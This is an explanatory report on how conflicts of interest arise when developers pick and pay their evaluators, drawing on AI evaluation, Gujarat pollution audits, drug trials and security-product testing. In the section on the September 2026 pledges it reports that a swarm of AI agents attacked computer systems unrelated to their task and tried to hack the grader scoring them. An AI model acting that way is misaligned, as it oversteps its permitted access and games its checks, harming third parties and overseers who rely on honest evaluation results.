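# Conflicts of interest in AI and cybersecurity evaluation when the developer chooses and funds its evaluators

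## How an evaluator comes to depend on the developer it tests

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards resist attempts to get round them. The developer, the company that builds the model or security product under test, runs its own evaluations and decides which results to publish. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test the developer's models or review its safety practices. They include government institutes, nonprofit research groups, universities, security firms and consultancies.

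The usual argument for outside evaluators is that a company may judge its own work too leniently. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, makes this argument but concedes that companies' internal evaluations were then more mature than independent ones and had better access to the relevant material. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly describes third-party evaluators as a check on companies' claims. It says their legitimacy often comes from having no conflict of interest and from choosing for themselves which risks to test. Both conditions are hard to meet when the company being tested owns nearly everything the test requires.

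### The kinds of outside testing

Some outside testing happens before release, when a developer gives an evaluator access to a model that the public cannot yet use. The AI Security Institute tests models both before and after release. In its early work, it piloted three levels of testing. Automated tests took a few days, and a standard round with manual work took one to two weeks. Full expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw dangerous abilities or behaviour out of the model, could take several weeks.

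An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access close to an employee's, so it can examine how the company trains and monitors its models as well as the finished product. A benchmark is a set of tasks or an ongoing contest that scores every model in the same way. Its owner may have no contact with developers, or may take a developer's money and show that developer the questions. In a partner programme, the developer gives chosen organisations early or exclusive use of a model, and the partners often report what they found with it. Any of these arrangements may be a commissioned evaluation, which the developer requests and pays for.

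Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises an October 2024 workshop at which Lama Ahmad, who led red-teaming work at OpenAI, divided the company's outside testing into three kinds. OpenAI invited outside experts to look for new risks, formed partnerships with specialist bodies such as government AI safety institutes, and supported independent research on better evaluation methods. All of this work involved an invitation, a partnership or funding from the company.

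### Why outsiders need permission

Before release, a model runs only on machines that the developer controls. After release, an outsider can usually open an account and send the model questions, but the developer writes the terms of use and can close the account. If a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can be downloaded, anyone can test a copy, but the developer still keeps the training records and the logs of internal use. Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and other speakers at the 2024 workshop wanted legal protection for outside evaluators. Deb Raji, an auditor and researcher, listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers auditors face.

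Developers have serious reasons to limit access, the most obvious being the risk of misuse. Measuring the most a model can do may require a version without safeguards, because safeguards hide some of its abilities, but that version would also be useful to a criminal. The AI Security Institute also notes that working out how a model might cause harm often requires highly sensitive information about particular routes to harm and the people who might follow them. The more groups a developer shares such material with, the more likely it is to leak.

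An evaluator who studies a developer's training methods learns the trade secrets that competitors would most like to know, and may also be working for one of those competitors. Evaluators may also see customer data. Records of how people use a model contain their private conversations and their employers' documents, which the developer has usually promised to protect.

Expertise is scarce on both sides. Few organisations can test a frontier model well, and the developer's engineers must spend time setting up access and answering questions for each one it admits. Ahmad told the workshop that developers had no clear framework for judging which evaluators to trust, or on which subjects. Industry groups told NTIA that requiring companies to publish internal assessments could make those assessments less thorough, because staff would look less hard for problems that the company would then have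 to announce.

These are good reasons for vetting evaluators, using secure rooms, and keeping attack instructions out of published reports. They are weaker reasons for having the developer do the vetting, because a regulator or an independent panel could apply the same security rules. The developer currently decides, and an outsider it turns down cannot easily tell whether the reason was security or a wish to avoid an awkward report.

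### Five points of influence

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, define independent evaluation as work in which evaluators use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and report what they find, without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. They add that the evaluator must be able to run and repeat the tests and have the means to continue over time. A developer can affect all of this at five points in an evaluation, from first contact to the next contract.

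The dependence starts with the developer's choice of evaluator. A developer can pick evaluators for their skill, speed, or reputation, or because the last project went smoothly. It can get a lenient evaluator without asking anyone to be lenient, because evaluators already differ in what they look for and how hard they push.

The developer also decides which version of the model the evaluator may test, for how long, and with what documents. An evaluator given one week cannot carry out the several weeks of red-teaming that the AI Security Institute reserves for its deepest tests, even if it is free to design the tests itself. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard of minimum conditions for independent third-party AI evaluations, therefore covers access, computing resources and time as well as freedom of analysis. Adan and colleagues point out that an evaluator with full control of a test's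 design may still be unable to examine many safety properties if it can only send the model questions and read its answers.

A developer may pay an evaluator in cash or in usage credits, which give free or prepaid use of its model. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and coded who controlled each project's resources. They counted a philanthropic grant as belonging to the evaluator for the period it covered, but a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. This result follows partly from the coding, which counts freedom from the provider's approval as part of independence. Even so, a laboratory that has built its testing around free use of a model will have to find the money to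 continue or stop when the credits run out.

Usage credits differ from attribution, which is public credit for a discovery, such as being named as the finder of a software flaw. Usage credits pay for work and can expire, while attribution builds a reputation and usually lasts. Attribution also rewards different behaviour, since evaluators earn more of it for a striking discovery than for reporting that they found nothing. An evaluator named on a report may not have been able to run the test. Adan and colleagues describe a 2025 joint exercise in which staff of Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and were credited as co-authors, but the published record documents no Kenyan role in running the models.

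Fourth, an evaluator may depend on the developer for permission to publish. A contract may let the developer delay the evaluator's report, require its approval before publication, or remove information from it, which is called a redaction right. Removing working instructions for an attack protects the public, while removing the number of failed tests protects the company. A reader who sees only a blacked-out line may not know which kind of information was removed.

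Last, the developer decides whether to invite the evaluator back, which can put pressure on the evaluator even if nobody makes a threat. Adan and colleagues draw here on the scholar Meredith Whittaker's account of "structural capture", in which researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them future access.

None of these ties proves that a given report is wrong. A conflict of interest is a tie that gives an evaluator a reason to favour one finding, whether or not it does so, and a reader can identify it from a contract or a funding statement. Bias is an error in the findings themselves, and showing it requires comparing those findings with the truth, if it becomes known, or with results from evaluators who lacked the tie. Findings from evaluators with no conflict can still be misleading as a set because of a selection effect, which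 is a bias that comes from the choice of who produces them.

### Nine honest evaluators

To illustrate the selection effect, suppose a model's safeguards fail in 10 per cent of attacks, and nine honest, competent evaluators each estimate that rate. Their estimates vary because they use different attacks and different scoring. Suppose the estimates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the true rate, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The average of all nine will usually be close to 10 per cent.

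If the developer sees all nine reports but the public sees only the three most favourable, the published reports will average about 8 per cent instead of 10, although no evaluator has altered a figure. In a sample of nine from a normal distribution, the three most favourable estimates lie on average 1.49, 0.93 and 0.57 standard deviations from the truth, a mean of about 1.0. The gap between the highest and lowest of the three averages only about 0.9 standard deviations, against 1.7 for three evaluators picked at random, so a reader who takes agreement as a sign of reliability will trust the published reports more than they deserve.

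A developer that picks its evaluators before testing starts can shift the published average less, because it has to forecast what each would find, perhaps from earlier reports or known methods. Suppose its forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the actual results. For normally distributed quantities, the expected shift is the correlation times the shift under perfect foresight, so it falls from 1.0 to 0.5 standard deviations, and the published average is about 9 per cent. Such forecasts account for only a quarter of the variation among evaluators, so the developer can be wrong about many of them and still get half the effect.

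How much this matters in practice depends on why the nine estimates differ. If the only cause is luck in a particular test run, nobody can forecast the differences, so the correlation is zero and the choice of evaluators does no harm. But if some groups habitually test harder than others, the developer can shift the average without meaning to by going back to the groups it found easy to work with. Choosing more groups reduces the shift. If the developer could forecast the estimates perfectly, publishing the best six of the nine instead of the best three would halve the shift, and publishing all nine would remove it.

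A developer may also favour a result that makes its model look less safe. A company selling a model's skill at finding vulnerabilities, software flaws an attacker could exploit, may prefer a high score for its ability to attack. A developer that sought out its harshest critics would get harsher results on average, which might suit it in private tests meant to catch faults before customers do.

### The value of being asked back

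The nine evaluators had no reason to shade their estimates. The prospect of more work supplies one. Its size is the drop in the chance of renewal that an unwelcome finding would cause, multiplied by the value of the future work:

expected loss = (chance of renewal after a welcome finding − chance after an unwelcome one) × value of future work

Suppose an evaluator hopes for $2 million of further business from a developer, and believes it has a 90 per cent chance of winning that business after a favourable report and a 60 per cent chance after an unfavourable one. The unfavourable report then has an expected cost of 0.3 × $2 million, or $600,000. The fee for the present job does not affect this figure, provided the developer pays it whatever the result. A small contract that might lead to a large one can therefore create a stronger incentive to report favourably than a large contract that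 nobody expects to renew.

Evaluators who charge nothing also value future work. For a nonprofit, another year working inside a leading developer may allow research that no one else can do and make it easier to recruit staff and raise grants. Refusing the developer's money removes only part of this value. How much the value influences the evaluator depends on how it believes the developer would react to unfavorable findings, and that belief may be mistaken.

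Evaluators also have reasons to be candid. An evaluator that softens its findings risks its reputation if the truth emerges, and in financial auditing, as NTIA notes, auditors can face liability for false assurance. Pleasing the developer is in an evaluator's interest only if the business it expects to lose by being candid outweighs the harm it expects from exposure. Exposure is less likely when no one else has the access to the model needed to repeat the test.

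### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed putting outside evaluators inside every frontier AI company. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had that summer attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. His plan had three steps: embedding evaluators in each company, setting common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress across companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

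These evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as an example. He wrote in the essay that Anthropic's reports on its models already ran to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) highlighted this admission in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

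The terms were generous on two of the five points. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026), evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Their presence would also be permanent, but that weakens the repeat-business incentive only if each evaluator's own place is secure. If the company can replace one group with another, each still has a renewal to lose. Amodei's precedent was banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But those supervisors answer to a regulator whose staff the bank does not choose, while a developer acting on a voluntary pledge picks its own evaluators.

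Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, responded favourably to the proposal. Karpf (2026), who reported their replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was less favourable. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition could make AI's risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He also asked whether the industry should be policing itself at all.

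On 29 September, President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and describes the commitments as voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they uncover.

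Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted, though, that writing the measures into law might eventually make sense.

Amodei (2026) later treated the Accord as support for his own plan, writing in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had "advocated similar steps across the industry". The steps are only loosely similar. Mascellino reports a requirement for an outside auditor, but no requirement that the auditor work inside the company and no rule on who selects or pays it. Reports to a board committee also differ from reports that the public can read. Each company could set those terms itself, and the first arrangements varied widely.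 Anthropic took in METR without a fee and Accenture, a consultancy, with one, while OpenAI reached separate agreements with four embedded assessors.

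## Pollution audits and drug trials: measured effects of choosing and paying the tester

The embedded evaluators of 2026 began work too recently for anyone to measure how dependence on a developer affects their findings. Better evidence comes from pollution audits and drug trials, where researchers have compared testers who depended on the company with testers who did not. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hire the auditors who measure their pollution, and drug companies pay for most drug trials.

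### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Gujarat's High Court set up the audit system in 1996. Each plant with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the plant hired and paid. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler smoke, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. Despite these rules, many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

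Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative at 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Of these plants, 233 were randomly assigned to the treatment group, and the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each treated plant and paid the auditors from a central pool raised for the study. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit covered the work and left a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest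 to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges repeated readings at a sample of the untreated plants without warning the auditors. For suspended particulate matter, a common air pollutant, auditors hired by the plants had reported 73 per cent of readings just under the legal limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, while the colleges found only 19 per cent in that range. The auditors had reported 7 per cent of readings above the limit, and the colleges found 59 per cent. Across all pollutants, 56 per cent of the repeat readings complied with the law, and the auditors' reports overstated compliance by 29 percentage points.

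The treatment cut those false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, but did not end them. Auditors at treated plants still reported 39 per cent of particulate readings as just under the limit, while 14 per cent of the repeat measurements fell in that range.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself and found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a treated plant than at an untreated one. The treatment therefore changed how the same firms behaved, and the improvement did not depend on recruiting more honest ones. However, better incentives for each evaluator would not prevent a developer from publishing only the three most favorable of nine honest reports.

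Treated plants also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below untreated plants about six months after the last audits. The fall came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator mostly kept severe penalties for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where it was over ten times. The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting, because it depends partly on a few very dirty untreated plants. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

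### A package that the experiment could not take apart

Every treated plant received the whole package, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, higher fees and repeat measurements. The sample was too small to test each part on its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could collect the higher fee and keep inventing numbers if there were no repeat measurements, and even with them, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win work unless auditors were randomly assigned.

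Pay for accuracy is a partial exception, because it began only in the second year. Reported pollution at treated plants then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to untreated plants, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But this comparison is not randomised, and something else may have changed between the two years.

The experiment therefore provides only weak support for any single reform, such as paying AI evaluators from a common fund while developers still choose them. It provides much stronger evidence about the ordinary system, in which auditors chosen by their clients produced unreliable reports despite certification, rotation and the threat of losing their licences.

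### Company money in drug trials

The evidence on drug trials comes from comparing trials that companies paid for with trials that they did not, because nobody has assigned sponsors at random. The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. It gathered 75 papers that made such comparisons for drugs or medical devices. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

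Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They were 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of independent studies had favourable results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 per cent of sponsored studies did. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. It had only four papers on harmful side effects, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

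Sloppy methods do not explain the gap. The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they randomised patients, concealed the allocation, followed patients up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people in the trial from knowing who received which treatment, but their conclusions matched their own results less often. A sponsored trial would tend to pass the usual checklist for bias, and the reviewers concluded that such checklists miss whatever produces the difference.

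The review's search ended in 2015, and more recent work is mixed. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of those with only industry money and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Striking successes attract citations, so both figures probably overstate how often results favour the sponsor in general. In cardiovascular trials, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no link between industry involvement and the size of the reported effect. But only 12 per cent of its trials had no industry funding, and the paper says it may have missed a link for that reason.

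A funder may affect a study's results through its control over the work as well as its money. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, cites a review of trials in which an industry funder had a strong chance to influence design, conduct or analysis. These trials reported effects 12 per cent more favourable, measured as an odds ratio, than comparable trials without that influence. The guide also counts free drugs, equipment and statistical help as funding. By the same reasoning, a developer that gives an AI evaluator usage credits but no cash is still funding it.

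### The same drugs under different sponsors

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials that tested exactly the same drugs against each other but had different funders. This addresses the possibility that the figures above reflect companies paying for trials of drugs that work, rather than bias from sponsorship. One pair was the antidepressant Effexor, made by Wyeth, and its rival Prozac, made by Eli Lilly. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone paid for, and in one of the three with other funding.

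Oostrom examined 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics and found that a drug appeared 49 per cent more effective, relative to the alternative in the same trial, when its manufacturer was involved. The effect rose to 83 per cent when she compared only industry-funded trials, where a rival company often had the opposite interest. She found no statistically significant effect for antipsychotics alone, which were a small part of the sample.

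The sponsorship effect can arise without anyone falsifying data. Most of it disappeared when Oostrom included unpublished trials, because trials in which the manufacturer's drug did well were more likely to be published. The trials were similar in length, dosage, size and types of patients, although she could not rule out unrecorded differences in design.

Companies can also gain by choosing the comparator, the treatment against which a trial tests the new drug. A mediocre drug looks better beside a placebo than beside the best existing treatment. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials used a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. Oostrom also found that sponsors tended to choose weaker competitors. Her 49 per cent figure does not include any advantage from that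 choice, because she compared only trials of the same pairs of drugs.

A company can also make its drug look better by choosing which outcome to emphasise. Suppose a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to help on any one measure. If a trial tracks ten independent measures, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, and the company can focus its article on that one. Oostrom ruled out this effect by using the same standard measure of improvement for each type of drug. It is unclear how much the practice favours sponsors, since Cochrane found selective reporting no more common in sponsored studies than in others.

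To counter some of these practices, a leading group of medical journal editors began in 2005 to refuse trials not registered in advance, so that there would be a record of a trial even if its result was unfavourable. Oostrom found a significantly smaller sponsorship effect after the change. Other norms of openness were also shifting at the time, so registration may not account for the whole reduction.

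### Auditors who believe their own figures

The Gujarat auditors must often have known that their numbers were false. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, studied a less deliberate kind of error. They gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five short cases in which the accounting rules were open to interpretation. Half read that the company whose accounts they were judging had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The company's auditors approved the accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the investor's auditors.

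The difference is modest, and the cases were hypothetical. The auditors' own valuations, a second measure, differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant. The auditors also had unusual reasons for caution. All had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a criminal conviction, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". A line of text about who had hired them still shifted their approvals, even though they had no real client, no fee at stake and no prospect of future work.

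Two further experiments used members of the public. In one, 112 people negotiated the sale of a company in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the experimenter an estimate of the company's value, and earned a bonus if it was close to a figure set by impartial experts. The experts' figure was $14 million, while the sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents $9.8 million.

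When the researchers asked the agents how much their roles had influenced these private estimates, the agents acknowledged shifts that together explained only about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap. The private estimates did not differ significantly between agents who received a fixed fee, a payment tied to the client's result, or a chance of future business. In the remaining experiment, every agent received a fixed fee, and the two sides still differed by more than $5 million.

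Moore and colleagues had fewer than 20 agents on each pay scheme, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. Their agents had also begun as advocates, which an AI evaluator does only if it also advises the developer. Even so, the findings count against the idea that declining a fee makes an evaluator impartial. They also suggest that an evaluator's sincere belief in its own fairness is poor evidence that it is fair.

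In Gujarat, new incentives changed the same firms' reports. This is compatible with the previous result if the two involve different kinds of error. Auditors can stop inventing readings when it no longer pays, but they may not notice when they give a client the benefit of the doubt in an ambiguous case.

### How far the results carry over to AI

The researchers in Gujarat could catch a false reading because auditors and checkers used the same equipment at the same outlet, and the law set a limit. AI evaluation has few measurements of that kind. If one group reports that a model's safeguards fail in 5 per cent of attacks and another reports 15 per cent, the first may have been lenient or may have used weaker attacks. Paying evaluators for accuracy would require a trusted figure to compare their results with, which usually does not exist.

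A second group could check some of the work by rerunning a fixed set of tasks on the same version of the model or rescoring the saved answers. This would expose invented results, but not an evaluator who stopped looking too soon. In that respect, much AI evaluation is more like auditing the ambiguous accounts in Moore's study than measuring smoke from a boiler.

AI evaluators are also less likely to fabricate results than the auditors in Gujarat were. Those auditors often charged plants less for a report than the work would have cost, and the regulator gave the reports only a cursory review because it expected them to be inaccurate. The best-known AI evaluators publish under their own names for readers who understand the methods. The 29 points of false compliance in Gujarat therefore don't indicate how often AI evaluators mislead, and a subtler bias would be harder to measure.

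With so few AI evaluators, random assignment would change less, but reputation might discipline evaluators more. The Gujarat experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, and their teams needed about a day for each visit. A lottery among three or four qualified AI groups would leave a developer with much the same evaluators as before, and each would need far longer to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is costly. They also expect reputation to discipline auditors better in a market with few firms, but add, citing recent American history, that reputation is not enough without oversight.

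Frontier AI also has few developers, which weakens the evaluators' position. A Gujarat audit team could take on up to 15 plants a year, so it could bear to lose one client. An evaluator that falls out with one leading AI developer may lose access to a large share of the models it studies.

Of the effects found in drug trials, selective publication probably applies best to AI evaluation, since it requires only that a company see results before the public does and be able to withhold some. It is also the hardest to check. Oostrom could estimate it because other researchers had already found unpublished trials in registries, regulators' files and company records. An AI developer can commission a test and receive an unfavorable result without any outsider learning that the test took place.

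Choices of comparator and outcome are easier to spot. A developer announcing a model decides which rivals to compare it with, how much compute each may use, and which benchmarks to report. A knowledgeable reader can notice a missing rival or benchmark, and anyone with access to the released models can repeat the comparison.

The fall in pollution is the result least certain to carry over to AI. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their pollution when accurate reports reached a regulator that was already willing to cut off their electricity. More truthful reports on AI models would change what developers do only if a bad report had consequences for them too.

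## Security product tests paid for by the companies being tested

Companies that sell antivirus and other security software, known as vendors, were hiring outside testers long before AI developers did. Several vendors, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, are now partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws with AI. A tester can in principle buy a security product without asking the vendor, which is impossible with an unreleased AI model. Vendors have still kept much control over which tests take place and which results buyers see.

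### How a laboratory tests a security product

Endpoint protection is software that guards laptops, servers and other devices. Early antivirus programs mostly compared files with a list of known malicious ones. Newer products also monitor how programs behave, and many record that behaviour and alert a company's security staff.

A laboratory installs each product on similar machines, attacks them all in the same way, and records whether the product blocked the attack, noticed it or missed it. The laboratory also runs harmless software, to identify products that stop attacks by blocking legitimate programs as well. *Enterprise Endpoint Security* (2025) reports a test of seven products by SE Labs, a British laboratory. Trellix had the lowest total score, 97 per cent, with 93 per cent for protection and 100 per cent for leaving legitimate software alone. It still earned SE Labs' top award, as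 did the other six. The award therefore doesn't help a buyer choose between the seven, though all of them may well have been good products.

Test results depend heavily on the product's settings. Strict settings stop more attacks but also interrupt more ordinary work. A vendor that configures its own product may choose settings too disruptive for any customer to use, but a laboratory that configures it without the vendor's help may leave an important feature switched off.

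### Who pays

Vendors provide much of the money for security product tests. They pay for private tests, whose results only they receive, and often for a place in public ones. Some laboratories also charge vendors to use a logo or reprint a report in advertisements. These fees depend on good results, since no vendor will pay to advertise bad ones.

Some laboratories also sell their test reports to buyers of security products. NSS Labs, a laboratory in Texas, charged $2,500 for a comparison of all the products in its 2017 endpoint test, or $750 for a report on one of them, according to Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike's Effort to Block Industry Report Fails*. A laboratory that depends on such sales has less reason to please vendors, though it may have a reason to produce striking results.

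A private test lets a vendor find and fix faults before attackers do. It also lets the vendor rehearse for a public test and enter only if it expects to do well. Private results can count towards public awards. When Sophos (2026) announced three wins at the SE Labs Awards, it said the awards drew on public tests, private assessments and customer feedback. Buyers therefore cannot check all the evidence behind the awards.

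Some laboratories also keep failures private. AV-Comparatives reported in *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) that a large number of products had taken part, but it publicly named only the nine that earned certification, so a buyer cannot tell whether a missing product failed or never entered. More vendors probably enter because failures stay private, but the public record then lacks those results, just as it lacked the unpublished drug trials that Oostrom had to track down.

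### CrowdStrike's attempt to stop a test

In April 2016 CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs to test its Falcon product privately. CrowdStrike considered the results inaccurate, and NSS Labs did more testing. While the two were discussing a third round, NSS Labs announced that it would also test Falcon publicly. CrowdStrike refused to take part, so NSS Labs used a copy from Constellation, a CrowdStrike customer, and did not charge CrowdStrike for the public test.

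CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs on 10 February 2017 to stop it from presenting the results at the RSA Conference, a large security trade event, on 14 February. On 13 February the court refused to block publication, and NSS Labs published the results the next day, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results*. CrowdStrike's Falcon came 12th out of 13 products and received a "caution" rating. Cylance, which came third, put out a press release about its "recommended" rating.

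The contract for the private test barred NSS Labs from using CrowdStrike's confidential information in a public test. In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc*, the US District Court for the District of Delaware found no sign that NSS Labs had done so. NSS Labs had tested CrowdStrike's Falcon product by attacking it and observing the results, so its report described Falcon's performance without revealing how the product worked.

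The judge also compared the harm to each side. CrowdStrike could publicly dispute a mistaken result, but NSS Labs could not easily recover if the court wrongly delayed publication, because security products change so fast that buyers soon lose interest in tests of old ones. NSS Labs' business would be at risk if any vendor that questioned its methods could stop it from publishing.

The court did not decide whether the test was accurate. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, called it "bad tests, bad data and bad results" in Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Fails In Bid To Stop NSS Labs From Publishing Test Results*. He also objected that NSS Labs presented itself as unbiased while making money from test reports and its own security platforms. When the companies settled in May 2019, NSS Labs withdrew its Falcon results and acknowledged that the testing had been incomplete and that it had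 not properly configured the product with its prevention features turned on.

A retraction agreed in a settlement is weaker evidence than an outside review, but it supports CrowdStrike's complaint on a point the vendor was well placed to check. The retraction came 27 months after publication, when, by the court's reasoning, few buyers would still have cared. Testers that don't need a vendor's consent can still get results wrong, and a vendor's refusal to cooperate can make their tests worse.

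### Licence terms that forbid testing

CrowdStrike's standard terms barred customers from giving outsiders access to its products and prohibited "any competitive analysis on the Products". Many software licences have similar terms, often a ban on publishing test results without the vendor's consent. Lawyers call these DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the 1980s showed Oracle's database software performing poorly. Oracle responded by forbidding its customers to publish such tests without permission.

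A vendor can have fair reasons for such a clause, since a competitor might buy the product to study it or publish a rigged comparison. But the clause also applies to honest laboratories. A laboratory that buys a licence accepts the ban, and one that borrows a copy may put the lender in breach. If the product depends on the vendor's servers, as much security software now does, the vendor can also end a test by closing the account.

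CrowdStrike argued that NSS Labs had induced Constellation, a CrowdStrike customer, to break its contract. The court saw no evidence that NSS Labs knew of the contract, and added that if anyone had breached it, Constellation had. Any breach had also already happened, so there was nothing left to prevent. This reasoning helped NSS Labs more than Constellation, since a company thinking of lending its software to a tester would still have to consider whether to risk a dispute with the firm that protects its network.

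The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 limits these clauses. It voids terms that stop customers from assessing a product's performance if they appear in form contracts, which customers accept without negotiating. The court cited the Act as evidence that the public has an interest in such assessments, but did not rule on whether it voided CrowdStrike's clause. The Act also may not help a laboratory that negotiated its own contract with a vendor.

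### NSS Labs against the vendors

On 18 September 2018, NSS Labs filed an antitrust suit in California against CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). AMTSO is a nonprofit founded in 2008 to improve security software testing. SecurityWeek's *Simmering Tensions in the Antivirus World Erupt Again* reported that it had 51 members, including the three vendors and NSS Labs.

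AMTSO had adopted its first testing standard that May, against NSS Labs' opposition. NSS Labs claimed that the vendors let only laboratories that followed the standard test their products, according to MSSP Alert's *NSS Labs Sues CrowdStrike, ESET, Symantec Claiming Security Testing Conspiracy*. It also alleged that the vendors had threatened not to do business with testers that voted against the standard, according to Competition Policy International's *NSS Labs files antitrust suit against multiple cybersecurity vendors*. A single vendor may usually decline to work with a laboratory it distrusts, but NSS Labs accused these vendors of refusing together, which would leave a laboratory with few products it could test on normal terms.

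CrowdStrike left the case through the May 2019 settlement. The court then granted Symantec's request to dismiss the complaint for failing to state a legal claim, according to Symantec's lawyers, Wilson Sonsini (2019). In ruling on such a request, a court decides only whether the allegations would break the law if they were true, so no court weighed the evidence for a boycott. NSS Labs (2019) dropped the suit on 3 December "without prejudice", which means it kept the right to sue again. It closed in October 2020, citing the effects of the pandemic.

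### What AMTSO's standard corrected

Under the standard, a laboratory must give public notice of a test, publish a plan for it, and disclose how it funds the test and any material conflict of interest. Vendors can comment and dispute results. The laboratory may charge vendors for taking an active part in the test, but not just for having their products included. AMTSO accepts suggestions for changes to the standard from anyone and reviews the text on a rolling six-month schedule.

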